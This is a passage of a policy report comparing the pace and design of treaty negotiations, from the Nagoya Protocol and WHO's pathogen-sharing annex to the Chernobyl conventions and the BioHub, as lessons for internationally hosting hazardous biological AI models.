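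A hosting negotiation would probably reopen two of these disputes. If someone fine-tuned a hosted model, or trained a new one on its outputs, states would have to decide whether the result should be hosted too, which is close to the argument over derivatives. Compliance abroad would matter at least as much as it did at Nagoya, because states would want to know that a laboratory in another country had handed over its files. Traditional knowledge would hardly come up, which might make the talks shorter.

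### The deal at Nagoya

When the conference opened on 18 October 2010, the draft still had gaps on all the main disputes. Small groups worked for ten days but did not settle the most contentious points. The Japanese presidency then called what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes as a "secret" meeting of the European Union, the African Group, Norway and Brazil to prepare guidance for ministers. Several Asian and Latin American countries were furious at being left out. On Thursday 28 October, ministers discussed a Japanese compromise, and the talks ran through the night. After an informal breakfast on Friday, they had a text that every party might accept.

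The negotiators reached agreement mainly by deleting contested phrases or replacing them with short, general wording. Many delegates called the outcome a "masterpiece in creative ambiguity", and one observed that the vague compliance rules would give lawyers plenty of work. Some thought that more time would have produced a sounder legal text, but most feared that the process would lose momentum if it failed in Nagoya. One experienced negotiator doubted that more talks would help, warning that "the longer you keep negotiating these provisions the more substance you stand to lose."

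The text then nearly failed for a reason unrelated to its content. On Friday night the European Union insisted on adopting the Protocol together with a ten-year strategic plan for biodiversity and a decision on funding. Cuba, Bolivia and others demanded separate decisions, and Cuba, according to Natural Justice, threatened to block the Protocol otherwise. The president, Ryu Matsumoto, resolved the dispute by asking delegates to confirm that nobody opposed any of the three, then having them adopt each one separately. Venezuela, Cuba and Bolivia put their objections on record but let the Protocol pass. Namibia's delegate said that it was not the best document but "we can live with it". By then it was early on Saturday 30 October, although the official date of adoption is the 29th.

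That standoff was possible because the protocol needed consensus, so one determined country could have blocked it after more than six years of work. A few states founding an international host would face less of that risk. Vague drafting would also be a poor way for them to settle disagreements, at least over custody. A treaty can leave national laws to define a fair share of benefits. But if it leaves open whether laboratories must hand over a model's weights, some laboratories will keep them, and a leak from one of those would defeat the purpose of international hosting.

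### The sequence data that the Protocol left out

Neither the Protocol's definitions nor its article on scope mentions digital sequence information. A provider can set terms for the use of sequence data in a permit. If it doesn't, a researcher can sequence the sample and upload the result, and anyone who downloads it may owe the provider nothing.

Governments took up the problem at COP13 in 2016, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). At COP15 in 2022 they agreed to create a multilateral mechanism with a global fund, according to the official statement in ICSF's *Biodiversity COP 16 Important Agreement Reached* (2024). They agreed on the working rules on 2 November 2024, at COP16 in Cali, Colombia. The Cali Fund opened in Rome in February 2025, according to MeteoWeb's *COP16.2, lanciato il Fondo di Cali* (2025), more than eight years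 after the first discussion and more than 14 years after the Protocol was adopted.

The fund invites larger companies in sectors that rely on sequence data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Payment is voluntary, and the fund does not try to trace who used which sequence. Half the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities. El Espectador's *COP17* lists artificial intelligence among the sectors invited, along with pharmaceuticals and agribusiness.

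Few companies have paid into the UN biodiversity fund. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* put the total at $7,085 from three firms in October 2026, with another $3,571 pledged. By 10 November the total was $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable, and no major pharmaceutical, agricultural or biotechnology company had contributed. The fund's designers had spoken of a billion dollars a year, and after some 20 months it held about 0.001% of one year's target.

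Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told The Straits Times that a firm may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Firms also worry about paying twice, because countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa have their own benefit-sharing laws. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*, a legal briefing written before the 2026 summit, says that governments had no agreed definition of digital sequence information. DNA and RNA sequences were the first group in the drafts, but proteins and the products of metabolism might count too.

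COP17, held in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, settled little of this. Delegates confirmed the suggested rates, as reported in Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, but put off several of the remaining rules until COP18 in 2028, so the two-year calendar that slowed the original negotiations is still adding to the delay.

### Did technology overtake the treaty?

The Protocol would probably have had the same gap on gene sequence data even if it had been finished in 2006. People sometimes say that sequencing arrived during the talks and made the treaty obsolete, but scientists completed the Human Genome Project in April 2003, ten months before the negotiating mandate, and its results went into public databases. The delegates who adopted the Protocol at Nagoya also urged governments to be cautious about releasing synthetic life into the environment, so they were aware of how biology was developing.

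It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the drafters built their rules around physical samples while a growing share of the research moved to data. Asianet Newsable reports that the three big linked sequence databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, now record 34 million downloads a year, and that only 16% of their sequences have a recorded country of origin. A permit system for samples therefore misses a large part of what companies do with genetic resources. It still covers researchers who want a new organism, because they have to collect it and the Protocol applies when they do.

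Technology explains the ten years since 2016 much less well, because by then all the negotiators knew about the gap. They took six years to agree that users of sequence data should share the benefits, and have spent four more negotiating who pays, how much and for what. Poor records of where sequences came from made those questions harder, but the main cause was the old dispute between providers and users, in which companies now had a stronger position because they already had the data.

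The Protocol's rules applied to the physical sample, but the sample's value could leave the country in another form. A hosting treaty that covered model weights but not training data would have a similar gap. For hosting, what a treaty regulates may therefore matter as much as how quickly it is agreed.

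## The pathogen-sharing annex talks since 2025

The talks on the PABS annex have been far more intensive than those that produced the Nagoya Protocol. The IGWG held about 62 days of formal meetings in its first 16 months, while the Nagoya working group held 56 in more than five and a half years. Even so, the IGWG's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text.

### Why governments left the annex until last

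WHO member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, with a deadline of May 2024. In late 2023 they still had no text ready to adopt. According to WHO's official report on that session, delegates had finished reviewing the proposed negotiating text, and small groups would continue redrafting individual articles over the winter. Member states missed the deadline and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, about 41 months after deciding to negotiate.

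Delegates finished the treaty partly by moving the details of pathogen sharing into the annex. They probably did so because they could not agree on who must share what, and on which terms, and wanted to save the articles they had already settled. Lack of drafting time is a weaker explanation, because they had had proposals for laboratories and databases since at least 2024. Postponing these details has not brought the treaty into force any sooner, because no state can sign it without the annex.

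### Nine meetings and a missed deadline

The Assembly told the IGWG to bring a finished annex to the Assembly's May 2026 meeting, one year after the mandate, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, a critical article from Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet. Most of the dates below come from WHO's published timetable for the group, and the rest from WHO news releases and reports of the later rounds.

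| Meeting | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9–10 July 2025 | 2 |
| Second | 15–19 September 2025 | 5 |
| Third | 3–7 November 2025 | 5 |
| Fourth | 1–5 December 2025 and 20–22 January 2026 | 8 |
| Fifth | 9–14 February 2026 | 6 |
| Sixth | 23–28 March and 27 April–1 May 2026 | 11 |
| Seventh | Two weeks in July 2026 | about 10 |
| Eighth | 14–18 September 2026 | 5 |
| Ninth | 2–13 November 2026 | 10 |

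The group adopted its working methods and a timeline at its first meeting. By its third, in November 2025, it had a draft annex from its Bureau (the co-chairs and vice-chairs), according to WHO's *Report of the meeting*. Delegates had a single text to work from within six months of the mandate, compared with 69 months for the Nagoya negotiators.

Countries had a text but did not reach agreement by the May 2026 deadline. In early February, Cullinan (2026) reported in *Tedros Expresses Confidence That Pandemic Talks Will Meet 'Absolute Deadline'* that Tedros, WHO's Director-General, was confident member states would meet what he called the "absolute deadline" of May. The March meeting ended without a deal, and WHO (2026) announced an extra week of talks at the end of April. On the last day of that week, countries agreed that they needed more time, according to WHO (2026). The Assembly then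 extended the talks by a year, to May 2027.

Three more rounds followed in 2026. In July the African Group proposed a new design for the whole system, which it calls the federated model. In September delegates worked on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it finds one, and the advisory group that would help run the system. The November round made progress on sharing benefits within a legally binding system and on the roles of the different partners, according to the AFP report *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, published by Boursorama. Co-chair Tovar da Silva Nunes, Brazil's ambassador, spoke of significant progress. The other co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, who had joined during that meeting, called the discussions remarkably constructive.

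Official statements are a poor guide to how close the talks are to finishing. WHO (2026) reported in January that countries had "advanced" their negotiations, and used the same verb of the July round and again in September and November. Each report may well have been accurate, but a reader who relied on them in January would have expected a finished annex by May.

The delegations that saw no reason to rush in September told Ramakrishnan, who writes for Third World Network, that each element under discussion was a foundation for the rest of the system. A mistake in the definition, for instance, would carry through to every duty that depends on it. Three days after the round ended, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported the opposite advice from one of the architects of the original agreement.

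Rebel News lists further rounds on 11–15 January, 15–19 February and 15–25 March 2027, and Boursorama gives the same months. Those dates would give delegates 19 more working days of talks before the Assembly meets in May, a little under a third of the time they have already spent.

### Contracts with manufacturers

The Pandemic Agreement aims to secure 20% of production for WHO in an emergency. Each "participating manufacturer" would donate at least half of its share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The agreement leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex, and that definition will largely determine how many doses the 20% amounts to.

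Most developing countries want every company that uses material or sequences from the system to sign a standard contract fixing the terms of access and the benefits due in return. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that regional groups covering Africa, South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean all called for legal certainty when the September round opened, and that most of their speakers specifically asked for contracts. The European Union opposes such contracts. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach" to the talks.

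The dispute is hard to settle because a country hands over a sample or a sequence in the first days of an outbreak, but a vaccine arrives months later at best. Once the country has shared the sequence, it has nothing left to bargain with. Developing countries therefore want manufacturers to put their promises in writing beforehand. Pakistan's delegate argued that voluntary contributions and goodwill could not replace a binding link between access and benefits.

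The European position also has some merit. If a laboratory must sign a contract before it can look at a new virus, work on a vaccine may start later, which hurts everyone. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, answered that standard terms agreed in advance would spare countries from negotiating case by case during a pandemic. That seems right for companies willing to sign, but the position of American manufacturers is uncertain because the United States says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026.

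### Anonymous downloads, laboratories and databases

A contract benefits a supplier country only if companies need to sign it, but anyone can still download sequences anonymously from the large public databases. Researchers value this access because it lets a laboratory anywhere start work within minutes and compare a new virus with thousands of old ones.

Registering users is the obvious way for a country to find out who has used its data, and a registration system is easy enough to build. But if a PABS database requires users to register and an open database holds the same sequence, a company that wants to avoid obligations will use the open one. Registration would therefore work properly only if countries kept new sequences out of the open databases. Delegates have to decide whether to require this, which would make data harder for everybody to use and which many scientists would regard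 as a serious loss.

The talks have made some progress on tracing. According to Ramakrishnan, countries broadly agree that every sample and sequence should carry a universal persistent identifier, a permanent label that stays with it between institutions. The label would show where a sequence came from, and a country could cite it when claiming its share. It would not show who had downloaded the sequence, so it does not settle the argument over anonymity.

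Countries also have not agreed on which laboratories and databases would hold the material or what duties would come with the role, though they seem to agree that they would share through "authorized or designated entities". In September the group asked WHO's secretariat for papers on a WHO Coordinated Laboratory Network and on how WHO might recognise sequence databases, and it set aside a session in October to hear from laboratories. These are sensible steps, but they came 14 months after the talks began and four months after the original deadline.

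Delegates have discussed who should sit on the advisory group and to whom it should report. The draft's governance section covers the group and also refers to the list of covered pathogens and the criteria for adding new ones. If the group advises on that list, its members will influence how far the duties of governments and companies extend, so neither side would want the other to choose the members.

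### Which pathogens, and how soon

The draft defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. This definition is clear in principle but hard to apply to a newly discovered virus. Countries had disagreed over whether to use a fixed list or assess the risk case by case, but in September they accepted that the annex needs both a list of known threats and a set of criteria for identifying new ones.

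Much of the remaining argument is about how to word the definition. Most developed countries want it to cover pathogens "including" those on the list and those that meet the criteria, which would leave room for others and let scientists respond to a threat that nobody foresaw. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", which would limit the definition to those two groups and make clear to governments exactly what they had promised to hand over. Delegates have agreed to use both a list and criteria, but they have not yet discussed the clauses that would contain them or decided what either will include.

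The drafting method makes it hard to tell how much countries have agreed. Square brackets around a phrase normally mean that countries disagree about it. The Bureau has begun to mark text in yellow to show early convergence, sometimes including text that is still in brackets. Several delegations told Ramakrishnan that they no longer knew the status of those passages.

The scope of the list also affects the benefits. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that can cause an international health emergency without causing a pandemic, but were unwilling to promise vaccines or medicines at the emergency stage. Other countries, rich and poor, suggested starting with a narrow list. This may be the easiest dispute to settle, since countries can expand a short list once they have seen whether the benefits arrive.

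Countries are finding it harder to agree on timing. Many, especially developed ones, want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen and then to share samples and sequences when other participants ask. The European Union worries that a government could find a dangerous virus and not report it because nobody is ill yet. Other governments reply that a virus in a remote animal reservoir may pose no immediate risk to people, and that they should assess it first. Countries agree that risk assessment should come first, then notification, then sharing, but they have not agreed to make any of these steps a legal duty. For many of them, that depends on what the system will offer in return, which in turn depends on the contracts.

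### The federated model and its rival

The African Group's federated model would settle several of these disputes by changing who holds the material. Pathogen samples and data would always stay with the country that found them or with a regional centre, or node. To use them, a manufacturer would need a data access agreement with the country or node and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Cullinan reported that Algeria, speaking for the group in November, argued that countries that supply the material would not trust a system that guaranteed access but provided benefits only when convenient.

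The European Union advocates what it calls a "hybrid model". In the September talks, it supported early notification and prompt sharing, and opposed the standard contracts that the federated model relies on. The African design gives suppliers lasting control over their material, so they can refuse a company that does not pay. The European approach puts more emphasis on getting the material to many laboratories quickly, and suppliers have to trust that benefits will follow.

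Both designs have weaknesses. Under the federated model, a company developing a vaccine against several related viruses might have to deal with several nodes, each with its own staff and perhaps its own criteria for approving users. Some regions would also need to build or expand secure databases before taking part. The European approach would be quicker to start, but it depends on supplier countries sharing promptly under terms that many of them have said they do not accept.

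The African proposal came in July 2026, two months after the annex should have been finished, and Algeria was still asking to discuss it at the start of November. So a group that has a draft text and meets almost every other month can still be arguing about the basic design after a year. Longer or more frequent sessions might not have prevented this, because delegates need time between sessions to consult their capitals and build alliances with other governments.

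### What remains after the annex is finished

If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement can open for signature, about 65 months after governments decided to negotiate. Each country then follows its own procedure for joining. In Canada, for example, the government would put the signed treaty before the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days. Members could debate it, but the cabinet would decide whether to ratify. The cabinet could also shorten the process if it judged the matter urgent.

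The Pandemic Agreement enters into force only after 60 ratifications, ten more than the Nagoya Protocol needed. If governments took as long to ratify it as they took to ratify Nagoya, it would bind its first parties in about January 2031, roughly nine years after the mandate. They may well be faster, since a new outbreak would make ratification more urgent. A further failure to agree in 2027 would push all of these dates back.

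To supply vaccines after entry into force, WHO would still need signed contracts with enough manufacturers to make the 20% target worth having. It would also need laboratories able to take samples safely, databases that apply the agreed terms, and staff to run the advisory group. Under the federated model, regions would have to set up their nodes as well. WHO could prepare much of this while countries ratify, but it cannot write the final contracts until delegates decide their terms.

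### Which disputes a hosting agreement would share

As far as published accounts show, the annex talks have not taken up AI models. Neither Ramakrishnan's account of the September round nor Cullinan's reports on the September and November openings lists them among the disputed subjects, and the draft definition Ramakrishnan quotes deals only with pathogens. It is unclear whether a developer who trained a biological AI model on sequences from the system would owe anything. Adding a rule on training to the data access agreements in the federated model would probably be simpler than amending the annex later.

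Several of the disputes are specific to pathogens. Hosting would not require anyone to ship live viruses between laboratories, or to decide whether benefits start at the first local outbreak or only in a pandemic. It would also avoid the argument over scarce vaccines, because scientists in different countries can use the same hosted model on the same day if the host has enough computing power. Governments could therefore promise generous access at fairly low cost, which should make it easier to agree on who benefits. A company that handed over a valuable model would still want compensation, and countries that had supplied training data might ask for a share of any resulting drug.

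Traceability should also be easier, as long as the files stay with the host. The IGWG is trying to trace sequences that anyone can copy, whereas a host could log each query as it ran. Commercial users might object, because their queries could reveal what they were working on. A drug company, for example, would want to know which governments could read the logs.

States negotiating a hosting agreement would have almost the same argument over definitions. They would have to decide which models were hazardous enough to host, and whether to define them by a list or a set of criteria. Countries with large AI industries might want a short, closed list so that their companies knew which models were covered, while biosecurity specialists would probably want criteria that could cover new kinds of model. The agreement might also require developers to report a dangerous capability soon after finding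 it, similar to the 24-hour notice. Developers could object, as the governments with remote reservoirs did, that the finding needs checking first and that nobody is at risk while the model stays private.

Control over access is likely to be the hardest of the shared disputes, because the African Group and the European Union have found it the hardest. The federated model suggests a possible compromise for hosting. Each state could keep its hazardous models in its own secure facility, under common rules and international inspection, instead of sending them to a single site abroad. Governments that regard such models as strategic assets would find this much easier to accept. But there would be more facilities to protect, and one badly run facility could leak a model to the whole world. States would therefore have to negotiate strict security standards for every facility before the first one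 opened.

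## Other agreements, fast and slow, and whether hosting needs a treaty

Governments took 80 months to go from a mandate to adopting the Nagoya Protocol, but they once did the same for two nuclear treaties in four months. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft one agreement on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and another on helping them deal with one. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September.

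The table compares these two treaties with four other negotiations, one of which failed. The dates when the nuclear conventions were adopted and entered into force come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

| Agreement | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Months from mandate to adoption | Months from mandate to entry into force |
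|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 4 | 5 |
| Assistance Convention | May 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | 4 | 9 |
| Amendments to the International Health Regulations | May 2022 | June 2024 | September 2025 | 24 | 40 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | January 2022 | May 2024 | Not in force at the end of 2025 | 28 | – |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 30 | 45 |
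| Biological Weapons Convention verification protocol | September 1994 | Never | Never | – | – |

The International Health Regulations are WHO's rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, wrote its convention to keep governments' use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The failed protocol would have added declarations and visits to the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

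Nagoya was much slower than any of the successes here. The PABS annex looks less unusual, because in November 2026 only 18 months had passed since its mandate, and three of the agreements in the table took longer than that to be adopted. The comparison makes the annex look slightly faster than it was, since countries had already argued over the same bargain while negotiating the Pandemic Agreement.

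### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

Chernobyl gave governments an urgent reason to agree. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, though he allows that swift action is sometimes possible and cites the Montreal Protocol as an example. There was a shock in that case too, because British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the mandate. But a crisis does not guarantee a quick agreement. Covid-19 was far deadlier than Chernobyl, and governments still needed two years to amend the Health Regulations.

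The nuclear experts also had working drafts of both agreements, which the IAEA had ready for the meeting. The early-warning agreement was based on guidelines for reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984 (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Soviet Union had helped write those guidelines, so the government with the most reason for embarrassment had already accepted much of their content. The biological weapons protocol failed even though government experts had spent 1992 and 1993 assessing possible verification measures before those talks began.

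A fast agreement can involve many countries. The Early Notification Convention drew experts from 62 countries to Vienna, but it needed the consent of only three states to enter into force 30 days later, while the Nagoya Protocol needed 50 ratifications. A state could consent to the convention simply by signing, and could also declare that it would apply the convention provisionally before it entered into force.

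The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, but they had to come from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A hosting treaty could use a similar rule and take effect once the countries that build most of the hazardous models had joined. Countries that stayed out could still cause trouble, but small countries with no such models could not delay the treaty.

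The Health Regulations do not require ratification. Amendments bind every party that does not reject them within a set period. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments, but they still took effect for most other countries. Hosting may not qualify for this shortcut, because WHO's constitution allows such regulations only on listed subjects, such as quarantine and the safety of biological products in international trade, and custody of AI models does not obviously fall under any of them.

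Money probably mattered too. Notifying neighbouring countries of an accident costs a reactor's owner very little, but rules on how to run reactors can cost a great deal, and governments took much longer to agree on them. The IAEA traces its Convention on Nuclear Safety to a conference in September 1991. Experts negotiated it from 1992 to 1994, according to NTI, and it entered into force in October 1996, five years after the conference. It relies more on incentives and peer review than on detailed requirements.

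Some governments later tried to strengthen that convention with an amendment and failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that American experts thought many older reactors might have to close if the convention required major work on them. It added that companies selling reactors viewed the amendment in terms of their own commercial opportunities and risks. This does not prove that financial interests defeated the amendment, and the Montreal Protocol shows that an industry's interests need not prevent agreement. A few companies made most of the chemicals that the protocol limits, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986.

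Governments also promised rather little after Chernobyl. Under the Assistance Convention, a country that receives a request for help must decide promptly whether it can give any, but it may refuse. Reporting is optional for accidents outside the listed civilian and military facilities. During the talks, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy* reported that the great powers were said to oppose covering fallout from weapons tests. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls the two conventions a considerable achievement, but thinks they underline governments' determination to keep national control of nuclear matters. A hosting agreement would require states to share control, so four months is a poor guide to how long it would take.

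The failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention is closer to hosting in its subject. From January 1995, negotiators worked on a system in which countries would declare relevant laboratories and accept visits from inspectors. The United States rejected the chairman's draft in July 2001, objecting that the system would not reliably catch cheats and that visits would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks ended without an agreed text, nearly seven years after the mandate. Inspections for undeclared AI models would face both objections again, and a copied file is easier to hide than a production plant.

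Better technology might eventually make cheating easier to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately, but most other ways of verifying an AI agreement need years of research first. They were writing about very large training runs for general-purpose systems, and suggest that inspectors might be able to ignore data centres with few AI chips. Many biological models need much less computing power, so a laboratory could train one in a facility that such inspectors would skip.

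Six well-known agreements prove little about any of this. The two nuclear conventions came from a single meeting after a single accident, so there are only five separate negotiations and at least four plausible explanations for why some went faster. The explanations also overlap, since a shock tends to make governments settle for the text they already have. The sample leaves out agreements that never got as far as a mandate, which makes diplomacy look quicker than it is. It does show that an agreement among many states can take less than a decade, but none of the six was finished within a year without a disaster to prompt it.

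Hosting has some of the conditions that speed up an agreement and lacks others. No accident on the scale of Chernobyl has pushed governments towards it. They have no draft treaty, although the written schemes for managed access would give them some of the technical rules. They could set a low threshold for entry into force. The commercial stakes would be moderate if the agreement covered only the few hazardous models, but would rise quickly if it also covered valuable drug-design tools.

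### How WHO opened a repository in six months

None of these timescales would apply if a host could open without a treaty, and WHO has already opened one kind of international host that way, the BioHub. It receives viruses that countries volunteer, grows and sequences them, and sends them to laboratories elsewhere. When Tedros proposed it on 13 November 2020, he said that the world needed an agreed system for sharing samples and that "it can't take years to negotiate" (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Proposes Swiss-Based Global Repository For Sharing Biological Samples*). Switzerland had already offered a high-security laboratory.

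WHO announced on 24 May 2021 that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Switzerland for the first facility, according to Covington's *WHO Launches Global BioHub for Pathogen Sharing* (2021). That was just over six months after the proposal. The first 16 entries in WHO's catalogue have 2021 reference numbers, so the laboratory, in the town of Spiez, apparently began receiving samples that year.

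The memorandum was between WHO and the host country, and everyone else joined by contract. A country depositing samples signs one standard agreement with WHO, and a laboratory receiving them signs another. Both can sign before an emergency, after which each shipment needs only a short form. By May 2023, according to WHO (2024), 19 countries and territories had signed at least one of the two agreements, among them Russia and the United States, and the system had completed 30 shipments. Delivery took an average of 35 days from a country's first expression of interest. The facility cost roughly 650,000 Swiss francs a year to run, which is very little for an international institution.

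WHO set up the BioHub this quickly by leaving out what was hard to agree. Depositing samples was voluntary, and the pilot covered only the virus that causes Covid-19. When countries asked to share mpox through it during the 2022 emergency, WHO had to refuse. Laboratories could not use the samples commercially. WHO had planned a third standard agreement for companies, but did not write it because governments had no agreed system for sharing benefits, the same dispute that has held up the PABS annex.

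The BioHub has since grown a little, and WHO's October 2025 catalogue includes mpox, Oropouche and MERS viruses. So a host can expand its collection without a new treaty, at least while participation is voluntary and nobody is making money.

An AI host would probably need longer than six months. Switzerland already had a suitable laboratory with trained staff for the BioHub, which sends material to laboratories that meet its safety checks. A host for hazardous models would have to stop the weights from leaving, and few governments would trust it until outside specialists had tried to break into its systems. The engineering might therefore take longer than the diplomacy.

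### Which legal form hosting needs

A host could use the same kinds of document. Contracts would be the quickest. A developer could agree to deposit a model's weights with the host and destroy or lock away its other copies, and each user could agree to conditions on what they run and publish. The contracts could include penalties, such as loss of access or a payment for damage. But they would bind only those who signed them, and a developer who preferred to publish the weights would not sign.

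A host-state agreement would settle where the computers stood and who protected them. It may legally be a treaty if the parties intend it to bind them, but it needs only the host organisation and one government. The agreement would matter more for AI than for virus samples, because the host country's courts might order the organisation to disclose a model, or the country's intelligence services might want a copy, and other states would insist on immunity from both. Its duration would also matter. Spiez Laboratory's *First Amendment to the Memorandum of Understanding* extends the BioHub's arrangement to March 2027, after which WHO and Switzerland can renew it for three years at a time. An AI host organisation with a similar agreement would need a plan for where the model weights would go if the host country declined to renew.

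A World Health Assembly resolution could give a host a mandate, a budget and some political standing. The Assembly meets every year, so governments could pass one fairly quickly if they agreed. But the resolution would only be a recommendation. In May 2021 the Assembly asked WHO to promote rapid sharing of samples and sequences, and WHO presents the BioHub as an answer to that request. The resolution didn't require any country to send a sample. WHO didn't wait for it either, since Tedros had proposed the BioHub six months earlier.

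States would need a treaty, or something very like it, to legally oblige each other to make private laboratories hand over hazardous weights and to admit inspectors to verify compliance. A treaty also survives a change of government better than a memorandum does, although parties can usually withdraw. Each government could compel its own laboratories through national law without a treaty, but it would have no assurance that other countries were doing the same, and it might hesitate to restrict its own scientists while their rivals abroad remained unrestricted.

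So a host could open without a treaty, but would need one to make deposit compulsory across borders. How much that matters depends on how many developers would deposit voluntarily, and nobody has good evidence on this. Commercial developers who already keep their weights private might see some value in a secure store that took responsibility for vetting users. Academic researchers, whose careers often depend on releasing their work, would have less reason to take part unless their funders required it.

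### A host outside government

CEPI, the vaccine funder, plans to go further in using contracts. Its planned platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, would combine data and AI tools for every stage of vaccine development, from spotting a new pathogen to applying for approval. It would also use AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. The stricter checks on users would apply to risky data as well as risky tools, and people who need the full range of data and tools would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners.

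CEPI needs many of those agreements anyway. The platform will hold human genomes, clinical records and companies' proprietary designs, which all need access controls, so the biosecurity conditions can go into the same contracts. An AI host could also save time by adding such conditions to contracts it already needs. The platform's design also includes a federated data architecture, which lets data stay with different holders, and an automated agent that would watch for misuse. CEPI is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the system.

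The project is too new to tell whether this is quick. CEPI says technical development is just beginning, and its strategy for 2027 to 2031 includes biosecurity. The project also raises political questions about which users and institutions to trust. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, which CEPI held with WHO's regional office for Africa, and at an earlier meeting of specialists said these decisions should depend on local context, under representative and transparent governance. CEPI is still working out what that governance will be.

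### The accords of September 2026

Two recent political agreements were reached faster than anything in the table. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

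A company could follow every part of this and still keep all its own weights, or publish them. An outside auditor might help by noticing that a company was about to release something hazardous, but would have no power to stop it under the terms reported. Many biological models also come from developers that did not sign. Google signed, but neither the Arc Institute nor any university did.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

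Like the convention governments agreed after Chernobyl, the incident channel lets each side warn the other and leaves both in full control of their own technology. It is weaker in one respect, because the 1986 convention made the warning a legal duty and specified what a government had to report, including the time, place and weather, whereas the published accounts of the dialogue mention no comparable duty. Still, a working channel between the two leading AI countries would be a sensible place to raise shared custody, because support from other governments would not make up for either country's opposition to an international host.

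### Do quick arrangements have enough authority?

Sceptics can fairly object that all these quick arrangements work by asking only willing people to do things they don't much mind doing. A voluntary host would hold the models of careful developers, who were already the least likely to release them recklessly. Like any small coalition, it would also have no power over laboratories elsewhere, and latecomers might resent its rules.

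Member governments could fix part of this themselves. They could make public research money conditional on depositing the most hazardous models with the host, and could later change their laws to cover private companies. The authority would come from national rules, and the host would store the files. This would cover a good share of the field if the main AI countries took part, but almost none of it otherwise.

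A quick arrangement might also remove the pressure for a stronger one, because governments could point to a small voluntary host and say they had dealt with the problem. The nuclear record is somewhat reassuring. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes how the two conventions of 1986 led to a protocol on liability in 1988, the safety convention in 1994 and then a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste. Governments did return to the harder subjects, but the first binding benchmarks for reactor safety came eight years after the Chernobyl accident.

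A host could follow the same sequence, with voluntary deposit first and compulsory deposit some years later. The delay would be harder to accept than it was for reactors, because developers outside the scheme could keep publishing hazardous models in the meantime.

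## How fast biological AI models appear and improve

A prominent new biological model has appeared about every four months since May 2024, while a treaty negotiation can take years. However, new abilities are much harder to count than new models, and some new models do a familiar job only slightly better than earlier ones.

### The main releases since 2024

The table lists nine of the best-known releases, with the number of calendar months between each and the one before it. Unlike the others, GPT-Rosalind is a language model that OpenAI specialised for biology.

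| Model and developer | Date | Gap in months | What was new | How users could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | – | Predicted the structure of proteins joined to DNA, RNA or small molecules | Web server; weights for academic use from November 2024 |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | June 2024 | 1 | Handled a protein's sequence, structure and function in one model | Smallest version for download, larger ones through an API |
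| Boltz-1 (MIT) | November 2024 | 5 | Roughly matched AlphaFold 3 with a quarter of the computing power | Open source |
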